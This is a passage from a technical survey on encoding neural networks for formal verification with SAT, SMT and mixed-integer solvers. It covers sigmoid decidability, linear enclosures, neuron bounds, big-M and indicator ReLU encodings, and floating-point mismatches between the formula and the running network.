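and the neuron outputs 1 exactly when m ≥ (n − b)/2. With five inputs and no bias, it fires when at least three agree. For example, a neuron with weights (1, 1, −1, 1, −1) and input (1, −1, −1, 1, 1) has three agreements, so z = 1 and it fires. Ties are common when n is even. With four inputs and no bias, z is 0 for 6 of the 16 possible inputs.

This is a counting constraint over Boolean variables, and it contains no real numbers even if the bias is a fraction. An SMT solver can take it as a sum of integers. A SAT solver needs it in Boolean form, and the obvious encoding lists every set of inputs that is large enough, as in "inputs 1, 2 and 3 agree, or inputs 1, 2 and 4 agree". For a neuron with five inputs and a threshold of three, there are 10 such sets. For one with 784 inputs and a threshold of 392, there are more than 10²³⁴.

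A circuit that keeps a running count avoids this. Let ℓᵢ be true if input i agrees with its weight, and let c(i, j) mean that at least j of the first i inputs agree. Then

c(i, j) ↔ c(i − 1, j) ∨ (ℓᵢ ∧ c(i − 1, j − 1)).

The five-input neuron needs at most 15 of these variables, and the 784-input neuron needs about 307,000. Another option is an ordered binary decision diagram, a flowchart that tests the inputs in a fixed order and ends in "true" or "false". Its nodes only have to distinguish the counts reached so far, so the five-input neuron takes 9 nodes and the 784-input neuron takes 154,056.

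According to *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026), Shi and colleagues compiled whole binary networks into such diagrams in 2020 to explain the networks' classifications. Once the diagram is built, a single pass through it shows whether fixing some of the inputs guarantees the output. Building it is difficult because a diagram for many neurons together can be exponentially larger than the diagrams for the separate neurons.

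Kar and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits. Each network has 784 input pixels and one hidden layer of 8 to 128 neurons. The weights are 0 or 1 in the networks for three digits and −1, 0 or 1 in the networks for all ten. Some of these networks receive the whole image at once, which makes them ordinary feedforward networks with step neurons. The largest of these, with 128 hidden neurons, classified 87% of the test images of the ten digits correctly.

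The others are spiking networks, in which each image arrives as a series of pulses over several time steps. A spiking neuron adds up the pulses it receives, fires when the total reaches a threshold τ, and then starts again from zero. The encoding gives each neuron a 0/1 variable pₜ for every time step t. If Sₜ is the weighted sum of the pulses arriving at step t and Aₜ₋₁ is the total from the previous step, the constraint is

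pₜ = 1 ↔ [(pₜ₋₁ = 0 → Aₜ₋₁ + Sₜ ≥ τ) ∧ (pₜ₋₁ = 1 → Sₜ ≥ τ)].

The reset multiplies the old total by 1 − pₜ₋₁. Linear constraints can't contain a product of two variables, but pₜ₋₁ can only be 0 or 1, so a case split can replace the product. Using four time steps raised the accuracy of the 128-neuron network to 92%, but requires a separate copy of every neuron's variable for each step.

Kar and colleagues then used Z3 to find sets of pixels that guarantee the network's output. For the three-digit networks, which had at most 32 hidden neurons, the search took 3 to 8 minutes on average with integer sums and 6 to 11 hours with a purely Boolean formula. Their Boolean formula lists the sufficient sets of inputs, so the comparison does not measure how a SAT solver would perform with a counting circuit. The ten-digit networks took 16 minutes to an hour with integer sums.

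### Sigmoid, tanh and the exponential function

The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is curved everywhere, so no finite number of linear cases describes it exactly. Multiplying out the fraction gives an exact constraint,

a · (exp(z) + 1) = exp(z),

but it contains an exponential and a product of two variables. Tanh leads to a similar equation.

The product alone would leave the problem decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer. Alfred Tarski proved this for arithmetic over the real numbers with addition and multiplication, although the known algorithms are very slow. Whether this arithmetic stays decidable when the exponential function is added has been an open question since the 1950s.

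Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, connected this question to neural networks. They proved that verification is decidable for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU neurons exactly if Tarski's question has a positive answer. (NLReLU is the rarely used function ln(ReLU(z) + 1).)

One direction follows from equations like the one above, which translate any such network into arithmetic with exponentials. The other direction has to show that network constraints are expressive enough to define multiplication. The key is an identity for 0 < x < 1:

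σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln(x).

The left side expands to [ln x − ln(1 − x)] − [ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)] + ln(1 + x), and everything except ln x cancels. With logarithms available, c = a · b can be written as ln c = ln a + ln b for positive numbers, and a few more cases cover zero and negative numbers.

This direction depends on NLReLU. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, Isac and colleagues show that a positive answer to Tarski's question would make verification decidable, but they leave the converse open. *Verisig* (2018) had already proved that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions about the weights. For deeper networks, decidability would follow from Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory. In November 2026, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm still described the decidability of exact verification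 with smooth activations as dependent on contested hypotheses in *Iterated Narrow Networks*.

### Answers up to a numerical error

Allowing a small error makes the problem decidable. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, first rewrite a formula so that all its atoms are equations of the form f = 0. They then choose a positive number δ and weaken each equation to |f| ≤ δ. A δ-complete solver gives one of two answers:

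- "unsat": the original formula has no solution.
- "δ-sat": the weakened formula has a solution.

If both are true, the solver may give either answer. An "unsat" answer is therefore as strong as one from an exact solver, and only the positive answer is weaker.

Suppose the query is whether σ(z) can reach 0.732 for z between 0 and 1. It can't, because σ(1) is about 0.7311. With δ = 0.01, the solver may still return "δ-sat", since the shortfall of 0.0009 is within the permitted error. With δ = 0.0001, it must return "unsat".

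The proof of decidability requires every variable to have a bounded range. This makes it possible to compute a grid spacing at which no function in the formula changes by more than δ/4 between neighbouring points. The solver then only has to evaluate the functions at finitely many points, with a small known error. In practice, solvers repeatedly narrow the interval for each variable, and split it when they can't narrow it further, rather than going through the whole grid. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) presents dReal, a solver of this kind that also produces proofs of its answers.

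For a network, the weakening applies to each neuron's equations separately, so every neuron may be wrong by up to δ. Later layers can amplify these errors, and a "δ-sat" input may therefore be far from violating the property. Running that input through the network shows whether it violates the property.

Gao and colleagues prove that the weakened problem is NP-complete for formulas with exponentials and trigonometric functions. Exact verification of ReLU networks is also NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case. Bournez and colleagues allow any answer when the closest output lies between δ and 2δ from the target region. They show that this version of the problem is still NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh, GELU and many other activations, even if no layer has more than six neurons.

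### Enclosing the curve between lines

The other common method keeps linear arithmetic and replaces the curve with a region that contains it. Between z = 0 and z = 0.5, for example, the sigmoid bends downwards. It therefore lies above the straight line joining its endpoints and below its tangent at 0:

0.5 + 0.2449z ≤ a ≤ 0.5 + 0.25z.

For negative z the curve bends the other way, so the two kinds of line swap roles. A formula made of such pieces over-approximates the network, allowing everything the network can do and some things it can't.

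Every run of the network still satisfies the looser formula, so an "unsat" answer also holds for the network. A "sat" answer may come from a solution that exists only because of the slack. To check, one runs the solver's input through the real network. If the property fails there, the counterexample is genuine. Otherwise it is spurious, and the property is still undecided because some other input may violate it.

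Suppose the claim is that a stays below 0.623 for every z between 0 and 0.5. The claim is true, because σ(0.5) is about 0.6225. The two lines above nevertheless allow z = 0.5 and a = 0.625, so the solver returns "sat". This counterexample is spurious, and it also indicates where the enclosure is too loose. Adding the tangent at z = 0.5,

a ≤ 0.6225 + 0.235(z − 0.5),

limits a to 0.6225, and the solver returns "unsat".

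This cycle of solving, checking and tightening goes back to Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, the 2010 work on a robot arm. They enclosed the sigmoid in boxes instead of sloping lines. The slope of the sigmoid is never more than 1/4, so over a step of width p it rises by at most p/4. For a z between kp and (k + 1)p, where k is an integer, the constraint is

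σ(kp) ≤ a ≤ σ(kp) + p/4.

With p = 0.5, the box that starts at z = 0 has a height of 0.125, whereas the two sloping lines are at most about 0.0026 apart on the same interval. Boxes therefore need a much smaller p for the same precision, and each extra box adds another case for the solver to check.

Their network had three hidden neurons and predicted the position of the end of the arm along one axis. All the training positions lay within 0.35 metres of the centre, and Pulina and Tacchella asked whether every prediction did too. They started with p = 0.5 and divided it by 1.1 after each spurious counterexample. The program found inputs for which the network's actual predictions lie beyond 0.55 metres, and proved that no prediction goes beyond 0.575 metres. The proof took 11 rounds and about 6 seconds.

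Starting with a fine enclosure was far slower. The solver proved a looser limit of 0.65 metres with each of three values of p:

| p | Variables | Clauses | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 seconds |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30 seconds |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | about 27 hours |

Pulina and Tacchella also used the spurious counterexamples to retrain the network. They added one to the training data, with the correct position from a simulator, and the provable limit fell from 0.575 to 0.4 metres. A second round lowered it to 0.355 metres. For comparison with the first round, they gave each of ten control networks a random extra example instead, and these reached limits between 0.47 and 0.6 metres. All these experiments used the same tiny network design.

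Grundt, Jurj and colleagues later built a rule for the sigmoid into the solver iSAT (*Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, 2022). Because the sigmoid is increasing, an interval [l, u] for z gives the interval [σ(l), σ(u)] for a, and an interval for a bounds z in the same way. They report that the rule was never slower than assembling the sigmoid from iSAT's basic operations, and that both methods clearly outperformed an approximation.

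Enclosures remain the usual choice in specialised verifiers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that only a handful of methods can handle S-shaped activations, all based on over-approximation. A ReLU encoding can be refined until it is exact by splitting the neuron into its two phases, but no number of splits makes the encoding of an S-shaped curve exact, and too many splits create more cases than a verifier can handle. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* therefore uses spurious counterexamples to guide the refinement.

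Much current work avoids the problem by considering only ReLU networks. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) mentions sigmoid and tanh as alternatives but, like many earlier papers, adopts ReLU. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) classifies activations by how well they suit an SMT-based tool. It lists ReLU6 as exact, sigmoid and ELU (which has an exponential branch for negative z) as requiring approximation, and GELU as incompatible because it needs transcendental functions. Classifying GELU as incompatible is stricter than necessary, since linear pieces can enclose it on a bounded interval, as they can a sigmoid.

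### Attention and other products of variables

Attention layers, the central component of transformers, fall outside linear arithmetic even before any exponential appears. An attention layer takes a sequence of vectors x₁, …, xₙ and computes from each a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ. These three steps are linear, because the matrices are constants. The layer then scores each pair of positions by the product of a query and a key:

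sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ.

Both factors depend on the input. If every vector is a single number and both matrices equal 1, the score is xᵢxⱼ, a product of two unknowns. A softmax turns the scores into weights, which requires exponentials, and the layer multiplies these weights by the values, which also depend on the input:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ softmax(sᵢ)ⱼ vⱼ.

A convolution uses the same weights for every input, whereas attention computes its weights from the input. A linear formula can't encode this, for the same reason that it can't treat a network's weights as unknowns. Attention's softmax can't be left out the way a classifier's final softmax can, because later calculations use its values and not just their order. Layer normalisation, which usually accompanies attention, causes a similar problem because, unlike batch normalisation, it divides by a standard deviation computed from the current input rather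 than by a constant.

A case split doesn't help with a product of two continuous variables, since xy is not linear on any region of the plane, however small. Bounds do help. If x ≥ l and y ≥ m, then (x − l)(y − m) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

xy ≥ mx + ly − lm.

The right side is linear, and the other combinations of lower and upper bounds give three more linear inequalities. Together, the four inequalities bound the product between planes that get closer to it as the ranges of x and y shrink. This encoding is again an over-approximation, so an "unsat" answer holds for the attention layer, but a "sat" answer needs checking.

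## Bounding each neuron and choosing the form of the constraints

The direct encoding leaves both phases of every ReLU neuron open, although many neurons can only be in one phase for the inputs under study. Lower and upper bounds on a neuron's pre-activation z identify these neurons, so the solver does not have to split cases for them. The bounds also provide the constants for encoding a ReLU with a 0/1 variable, as optimization solvers require.

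### Stable and unstable neurons

Suppose l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the region. If l ≥ 0, then a = z throughout the region, and if u ≤ 0, then a = 0. In either case the neuron is stable, and a single linear equation can replace its ReLU constraint. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable and still needs a case split.

In the three-input network, whose inputs range from 0 to 4, z₁ = 2x₁ + x₃ lies in [0, 12], so the first neuron is stable. For the second, z₂ = −x₁ + x₂ − x₃ lies in [−8, 4], so it is unstable.

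These bounds depend on the region. If the query fixes x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3, z₂ lies in [−4, 0]. The second neuron is then stable too, and the solver can prove that the class is 1 without a case split.

Stable neurons can make up most of a large network. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) checked whether changing each pixel of a digit image by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change the predicted digit. In a network with 48,064 ReLU neurons, an average of 312 were unstable per image. The number of unstable neurons predicted the running time better than the total number of neurons. For example, two networks each had 4,804 neurons but were trained with different methods. One averaged 121 unstable neurons and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds.

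Tjeng and colleagues also used bounds on the outputs. If the upper bound on one class's output is below the lower bound on another's, the first class can't have the highest output and can be left out of the query. On the faster of the two networks, the bounds were tight enough to settle more than 95% of the images without branching.

### Three ways to compute bounds

Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron using only the bounds on the previous layer. The lower bound on z is the bias plus the sum of each weight times a bound on its input, using the input's lower bound for positive weights and its upper bound for negative weights. The upper bound on z uses the opposite input bounds. For z₂, the lower bound is −4 + 0 − 4 = −8 and the upper bound is 0 + 4 + 0 = 4. Applying the ReLU to both bounds gives a₂ the range [0, 4], which is then used to bound the next layer. This takes about as much computation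 as running the network twice.

In the first layer these bounds are exact if the inputs vary independently. In later layers they are often loose, because interval arithmetic ignores that neurons share inputs. Suppose the small network had another hidden neuron with z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 13. The ranges [0, 12] for a₁ and [0, 4] for a₂ give an upper bound of 3. But a₁ = 12 requires x₁ = x₃ = 4, which makes a₂ = 0, so z₃ stays well below 3.

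Linear programming accounts for the shared inputs. It keeps the equations for all earlier neurons, encloses each unstable ReLU between straight lines, and minimizes and maximizes z. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) represents each unstable ReLU exactly, using a variable that must be 0 or 1, so it finds the true range of z if the solver finishes.

| Method | Upper bound on z₃ | Work per neuron |
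|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 3 | Two weighted sums |
| Linear programming | 1/3 | Two linear programs |
| Mixed-integer programming | −1 | Two mixed-integer programs |

Only the last method proves that this neuron is always inactive. With a bias of −14 instead of −13, linear programming would be enough.

These methods differ greatly in computing time. A single linear program is solvable in polynomial time, but a network with 300 hidden neurons needs 600, two per neuron, and they get larger with each layer. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) notes that this approach scales badly to deep and large networks. The time for a mixed-integer program can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons in the earlier layers. According to *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025), even powerful commercial solvers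 generally fail to produce accurate bounds when there are hundreds of unstable neurons.

A mixed-integer solver can still provide a valid upper bound on z if it stops early. While maximizing z, it tracks the largest value found so far and a proven limit that z cannot exceed. Only the proven limit is guaranteed to be an upper bound, because z may have a larger value that the solver has not yet found.

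### How much effort to spend on bounds

Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, showed how much tight bounds can help. They computed each neuron's bounds layer by layer, using mixed-integer programs that contained only the earlier layers, with a limit of five minutes per bound. They then searched for the smallest change to a digit image that would make the network assign it to a particular wrong class. The table compares these bounds with those computed by the solver, CPLEX, over 100 searches per network, each limited to 300 seconds.

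| Hidden neurons | Solved, solver's own bounds | Solved, tightened bounds | Average time, own bounds | Average time, tightened bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 s | 0.6 s |
| 48 | 97% | 100% | 48.2 s | 7.5 s |
| 46 | 64% | 100% | 158.5 s | 12.1 s |
| 54 | 24% | 98% | 263.0 s | 43.9 s |
| 70 | 7% | 67% | 290.9 s | 171.1 s |

These times exclude computing the bounds. Fischetti and Jo computed them once per network and saved them in a file, which is reasonable when many queries share the same bounds. For a single query, computing the bounds could take more time than it saves.

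The gains from linear programming are smaller. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) compared it with interval arithmetic on 1,080 trained networks. On problems solved with both kinds of bounds, the tighter bounds from linear programming reduced solving time to 57% of that with interval arithmetic (geometric mean). However, they barely increased the number of problems solved within the time limit.

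Tjeng and colleagues limit the computation by tightening bounds progressively. They start with interval arithmetic and use linear programming only for neurons that still appear unstable, because a tighter bound would not simplify the constraint of a neuron already known to be stable. On the faster 4,804-neuron network, this reduced the average time for computing bounds from 7.7 to 3.4 seconds per image without increasing the solving time.

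They also computed the bounds separately for the small region around each image. Using one set of bounds for all possible images instead raised the average total time from 3.5 to 58 seconds, not counting the hour it took to compute the shared set. For explanation queries, bounds for the whole domain similarly remain valid whichever features a query fixes, but repeating the interval arithmetic for each query takes little time and can make more neurons stable, as it did for z₂.

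The query can tighten the bounds further. Ehlers adds the condition on the outputs to the linear programs and repeats the whole calculation, since each set of bounds gives a tighter enclosure for the next. Suppose the query is to find an input in class 2, which requires 4a₂ > a₁. In the first round, linear programming raises the lower bound on z₂ from −8 to −4.4. The next two rounds raise it to about −2.9 and −2.0, and further rounds bring it closer and closer to 0. This is expected because a₂ must be positive for the network to predict class 2. These bounds hold only for inputs that satisfy the query, so they can't be reused for other queries.

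*ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs* (Grimstad and Andersson, 2019) applies the same idea when a network is part of a larger optimization problem, where the rest of the problem often limits the network's outputs. Grimstad and Andersson report that the tighter bounds can reduce solution times considerably.

### The big-M and indicator forms

A mixed-integer program can't contain an "or", so it needs another way to express the two phases. The big-M form uses a variable d that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. For the second neuron of the small network, with bounds −8 and 4, the constraints are

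- a₂ ≥ 0
- a₂ ≥ z₂
- a₂ ≤ z₂ + 8(1 − d)
- a₂ ≤ 4d

If d = 1, the third constraint becomes a₂ ≤ z₂. Together with the second it gives a₂ = z₂, and the first then requires z₂ ≥ 0. The fourth becomes a₂ ≤ 4, which is already true. If d = 0, the first and fourth constraints force a₂ to be 0, and the second then requires z₂ ≤ 0. The third becomes a₂ ≤ z₂ + 8, which holds because a₂ is 0 and z₂ is at least −8. The constants therefore have to be large enough that the third constraint rules out no valid values when d = 0, and the fourth rules out none when d = 1. For a neuron with bounds l and u, these two constraints are a ≤ z − l(1 − d) and a ≤ ud.

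Fischetti and Jo use an indicator form instead, which splits z₂ into a positive part a₂ and a negative part s₂:

- z₂ = a₂ − s₂, with a₂ ≥ 0 and s₂ ≥ 0
- d = 0 → a₂ ≤ 0
- d = 1 → s₂ ≤ 0

(They give 0 and 1 the opposite meanings.) The two implications ensure that at least one part is 0. Without them, z₂ = −3 would allow a₂ = 2 and s₂ = 5 as well as the correct a₂ = 0 and s₂ = 3.

The indicator form has no large constants, but MILP solvers usually convert the implications to a₂ ≤ 4d and s₂ ≤ 8(1 − d) internally, using bounds that they are given or compute. Since s₂ = a₂ − z₂, these are equivalent to the last two big-M constraints. After this conversion, the two forms differ only in the extra variable s₂.

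### The triangular relaxation

A mixed-integer solver begins by letting d take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. The fourth big-M constraint then gives d ≥ a₂/4. Substituting the smallest allowed d into the third constraint gives a₂ ≤ z₂ + 8 − 2a₂, or

a₂ ≤ (z₂ + 8)/3.

With a₂ ≥ 0 and a₂ ≥ z₂, this inequality encloses a triangle with corners at (−8, 0), (0, 0) and (4, 4). The upper edge joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In general, the inequality is a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Ehlers introduced this relaxation in his verifier Planet, and linear programs use it to compute bounds.

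The triangle is an over-approximation. At z₂ = 0, for example, it allows any a₂ up to 8/3, although the neuron outputs 0. The triangle is the tightest possible linear description if z₂ is the only thing known about the neuron's input. But a neuron usually has several inputs, and *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains that the big-M form does not account for the shape of the region they come from.

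This explains the loose bound on z₃ above. At the input (4, 4, 4), z₂ is −4 and the triangle allows a₂ to be as large as 4/3, which gives z₃ = 1/3. The inequality a₂ ≤ 4 − x₁ also holds for every input in the domain, because x₂ is at most 4 and x₃ is at least 0. Adding this inequality limits a₁ + a₂ to x₁ + x₃ + 4, which is at most 12. The linear program then gives the exact upper bound of −1 without any 0/1 variables.

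### Loose bounds and false bounds

The encoding remains correct when the bounds are loose. With bounds of −100 and 100 on z₂, the big-M constraints still force a₂ = max(z₂, 0) whenever d is 0 or 1. But the triangle becomes much larger. At z₂ = −4, it allows a₂ to reach 48 instead of 4/3, so the linear program rules out far fewer phase choices and the solver has to branch more. Loose bounds can also make a stable neuron appear unstable.

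Even using the larger of the two constants for both constraints weakens the relaxation. With 8 in place of 4, the upper edge becomes a₂ ≤ (z₂ + 8)/2, which allows a₂ = 4 at z₂ = 0. When Tjeng and colleagues made this change throughout the 4,804-neuron network, the average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to more than an hour. Nearly all the extra time went into computing bounds.

Very large constants also cause numerical errors. Solvers that compute with rounded numbers accept values of d within a small tolerance of 0 or 1. With a constant of one million, d = 0.000001 lets a neuron that should be inactive have an activation of 1.

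Loose bounds matter less in the if-then-else form because the constraint contains no constants that depend on them. They only keep the solver from fixing a phase or ruling out some values early.

A false bound is far more serious, because it can make the solver prove something untrue. Suppose the upper bound on z₂ is 2 instead of 4. The constraint a₂ ≤ 2d then excludes every input with z₂ > 2. If the claim is that o₁ never falls below −10, the solver returns "unsat", because a₂ ≤ 2 means that o₁ = a₁ − 4a₂ is at least −8. But the input (0, 4, 0) gives o₁ = −16. A false lower bound on z₂ of −2 instead of −8 also excludes inputs, such as (1, 1, 3), where z₂ = −3 and no value of d satisfies the constraints.

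Fixing a neuron's phase based on a false bound may leave inputs in the formula with the wrong outputs. For example, setting a₂ = 0 everywhere gives the input (1, 4, 0) outputs of 2 and −2, which puts it in class 1, although the network puts it in class 2.

False bounds can come from rounding errors, reusing one region's bounds for a larger region, or treating the best value an interrupted solver found as a proven limit. Computing the intervals with exact fractions, or always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, keeps rounding errors from making the bounds false.

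### Comparing the two encodings for explanations

*Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability* (Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha, 2025) tested whether the choice between the indicator and big-M forms matters in practice. The task was to find a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a prediction. The algorithm starts with all feature values fixed and frees them one at a time, keeping a feature free if the prediction is still guaranteed. Each step requires one call to the solver, CPLEX.

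Earlier work on such explanations used Fischetti and Jo's indicator form. Carvalho and colleagues adapted the big-M form of Tjeng and colleagues, and had to add a way of stating that some other class wins. For a predicted class i, they give every other class j a 0/1 variable qⱼ and require

oᵢ − oⱼ ≤ (uᵢ − lⱼ)(1 − qⱼ) and Σⱼ qⱼ ≥ 1,

where uᵢ and lⱼ are bounds on the outputs. At least one qⱼ must be 1, and for that class the constraint becomes oᵢ ≤ oⱼ.

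The big-M form needs one real variable and one constraint fewer per hidden neuron. For a network with n₀ inputs, N hidden neurons and m outputs, the totals are:

| | Indicator form | Big-M form |
|---|---|---|
| Real variables | n₀ + m + 2N | n₀ + m + N |
| 0/1 variables | N + m − 1 | N + m − 1 |
| Constraints | n₀ + 2m + 5N | n₀ + 2m + 4N |

For a network with 9 inputs, 40 hidden neurons and 2 outputs, the indicator form has 91 real variables and 213 constraints, and the big-M form has 51 real variables and 173 constraints. Both have 41 binary variables.

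Carvalho and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons on each of 12 public datasets, which had 9 to 32 features and 156 to 691 examples. They built each encoding ten times and explained every example. Most datasets gave results like those in the first three rows below, and spect was the main exception.

| Dataset (features) | Build time, indicator | Build time, big-M | Time per explanation, indicator | Time per explanation, big-M |
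|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart-statlog (13) | 3.76 s | 3.06 s | 0.41 s | 0.41 s |
| cleveland (13) | 5.28 s | 4.57 s | 0.69 s | 0.82 s |
| backache (32) | 5.04 s | 4.78 s | 11.44 s | 11.39 s |
| spect (22) | 4.81 s | 5.74 s | 2.64 s | 3.21 s |

The build time includes finding bounds for every neuron with the MILP solver. The big-M form was faster to build on 11 of the 12 datasets, by up to 18%. The indicator form had a lower average time per explanation on seven datasets, the big-M form had a lower one on three, and they were equal on two. These differences were small compared with the variation between examples.

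Carvalho and colleagues also report a saving of up to 16% in overall time, but they define overall time as the build time plus the time for a single explanation. Someone who explains many predictions builds the encoding only once. On the cleveland dataset, the big-M form takes 0.71 seconds less to build but 0.13 seconds longer per explanation, so on these averages it is slower in total by the sixth explanation.

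In a second experiment, they varied the size of the network on one dataset of voting records with 16 features. With one hidden layer of 10 to 100 neurons, the big-M form computed explanations about 8% to 41% faster, with the largest gain at 85 neurons. With two hidden layers of 10 to 40 neurons each, the two forms took similar times, which varied widely at the larger sizes. The choice of form therefore seems to matter little for networks with more than one hidden layer. This is consistent with the two forms having the same 0/1 variables and, after the solver's conversion, the same relaxation. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* still uses Fischetti and Jo's form.

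### Removing some of the 0/1 variables

Both forms use one 0/1 variable for every unstable neuron. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, show that some of these variables are unnecessary. The name stands for "sign-absolute reformulation theory", because they rewrite the ReLU as

ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2

and then look at the sign in front of each absolute value.

The small network shows why the sign matters. Finding the upper bound on o₁ = a₁ − 4a₂ means making a₂ as small as possible. The constraints a₂ ≥ 0 and a₂ ≥ z₂ stop it at exactly max(z₂, 0), so the solver gets the correct value, 12, without d or the two constraints that contain it. Finding the lower bound means making a₂ as large as possible, and the solver then needs d because nothing else keeps a₂ down to the correct value.

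In general, a neuron in the last hidden layer needs a 0/1 variable for only one of the two bounds on an output, which halves the total number of these variables for that layer across both calculations. Earlier layers keep all of theirs because their absolute values appear in the constraints rather than in the quantity being optimized. To use the saving throughout the network, Xu and colleagues compute bounds layer by layer, treating each layer in turn as if it were the last.

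They compared their encoding with a standard big-M encoding on ten image classifiers with 250 to 1,800 hidden neurons, using 100 images per network and a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. SART solved between one and six more images per network. The average time fell by 1.8% to 23.5% with timeouts included, and by 10% to 34.4% without them. On seven hard cases with a longer limit, SART was about 1.3 to 2.6 times as fast.

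The standard encoding in this comparison uses the larger of the two constants in both constraints, and SART does the same for its remaining 0/1 variables. Tjeng and colleagues found separate constants to be far better, so the gain over a well-tuned big-M encoding may be different.

Xu and colleagues also built a complete verifier, LayerABS, which first tries approximations that need less computation and uses the exact encoding only if they fail. Its average times were 34% to 58% lower than those of the verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. Most of this improvement comes from the approximations, since using SART instead of the standard encoding inside LayerABS reduced the times by only 2.8% to 8.6%.

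An SMT query has no quantity to optimize, but the same reasoning applies if the property is a single inequality on the outputs. For example, if the query is o₁ > 10, a smaller a₂ can only make the inequality easier to satisfy. The constraints a₂ ≥ 0 and a₂ ≥ z₂ are therefore enough, and the solver never has to choose the neuron's phase. A "sat" answer may contain a wrong value for a₂, but running the network on its input still gives o₁ > 10.

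### If-then-else or a mixed-integer program

An if-then-else formula for an SMT solver is better when the answer must be exact. General SMT solvers compute with fractions, whereas most MILP solvers round and accept small violations of the constraints. SMT solvers also support strict inequalities, so the formula can treat tied outputs exactly as the program does. A MILP solver only accepts ≤, ≥ and =, so the encoding by Carvalho and colleagues counts every tie as a possible change of class. The if-then-else form is also easier to combine with logical rules about the features, and it needs no bounds.

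A mixed-integer program is well suited to finding a largest or smallest value, such as the smallest change to an input that alters its class. It is also often faster when many neurons are unstable, because the relaxation can rule out many phase patterns at once. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, the MILP solver performed better than the SMT solver at computing explanations and found smallest-size explanations for two more datasets.

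An SMT formula can use the same relaxation. In the listing for the three-input network, one line can replace the ReLU constraint for a₁, and two more can supplement the one for a₂:

```
(assert (= a1 z1))                    ; z1 is never negative
(assert (and (<= (- 8.0) z2) (<= z2 4.0)))
(assert (<= (* 3.0 a2) (+ z2 8.0)))   ; upper edge of the triangle
```

These lines follow from the rest of the formula, so they do not change its solutions. They let the theory solver reject some combinations before it has chosen a phase for the second neuron. Ehlers tested such constraints on 500 queries about a network that predicts collisions between two vehicles. The SMT solver Yices and the MILP solver Gurobi were both too slow for practical use without the constraints. Adding them made both solvers much faster, and Gurobi overtook Ehlers's own verifier on most queries. Yices remained the slowest of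 the three, but it was the only one that used exact arithmetic.

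## Checking that the formula matches the network that runs

The direct encoding matches the network exactly over the real numbers. The network that runs, however, rounds its results to limited precision, usually 32 bits, so a property proved for the formula can still fail in the program. Mismatches can also come from errors in copying the network into the formula or from rounding in the solver.

### Copying the network

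A 32-bit floating-point number is a whole number of at most 24 bits multiplied by a power of two, so every stored weight is exactly a fraction. For example, 0.3 is stored as 5033165/16777216, which is about 0.000000012 too large. The formula should contain this fraction, written `(/ 5033165.0 16777216.0)` in SMT-LIB. In Python, `float(w).as_integer_ratio()` returns the numerator and denominator. PyTorch prints four decimal places by default, so copying printed weights can change each one by up to 0.00005.

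A weight matrix can also be transposed by mistake. PyTorch stores a layer's weights with one row per output, and *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* had to transpose them for a verifier that expected one row per input. If the layer has different numbers of inputs and outputs, the wrong orientation causes an error immediately. But in the earlier example with six layers of 50 neurons, five of the seven weight matrices are 50 × 50, and transposing any of them by mistake gives a valid formula for a different network.

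### Rounding and the order of addition

A program that uses 32-bit floating-point numbers rounds after every operation, so its result can depend on the order of the operations. The sum 16777216 + 1 needs 25 bits, and the program rounds it back to 16777216. So (16777216 + 1) − 16777216 gives 0, but (16777216 − 16777216) + 1 gives 1. Over the real numbers, both are 1.

Rounding can even change a neuron's phase. Consider a neuron with weights −0.1, −0.2 and 0.3, no bias, and all three inputs equal to 1:

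| Calculation | z | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, with the decimal weights | 0 | Inactive |
| Exact, with the stored 32-bit weights | 2⁻²⁷ | Active |
| 32-bit, (0.3 − 0.1) − 0.2 | 2⁻²⁶ | Active |
| 32-bit, (−0.1 − 0.2) + 0.3 | 0 | Inactive |

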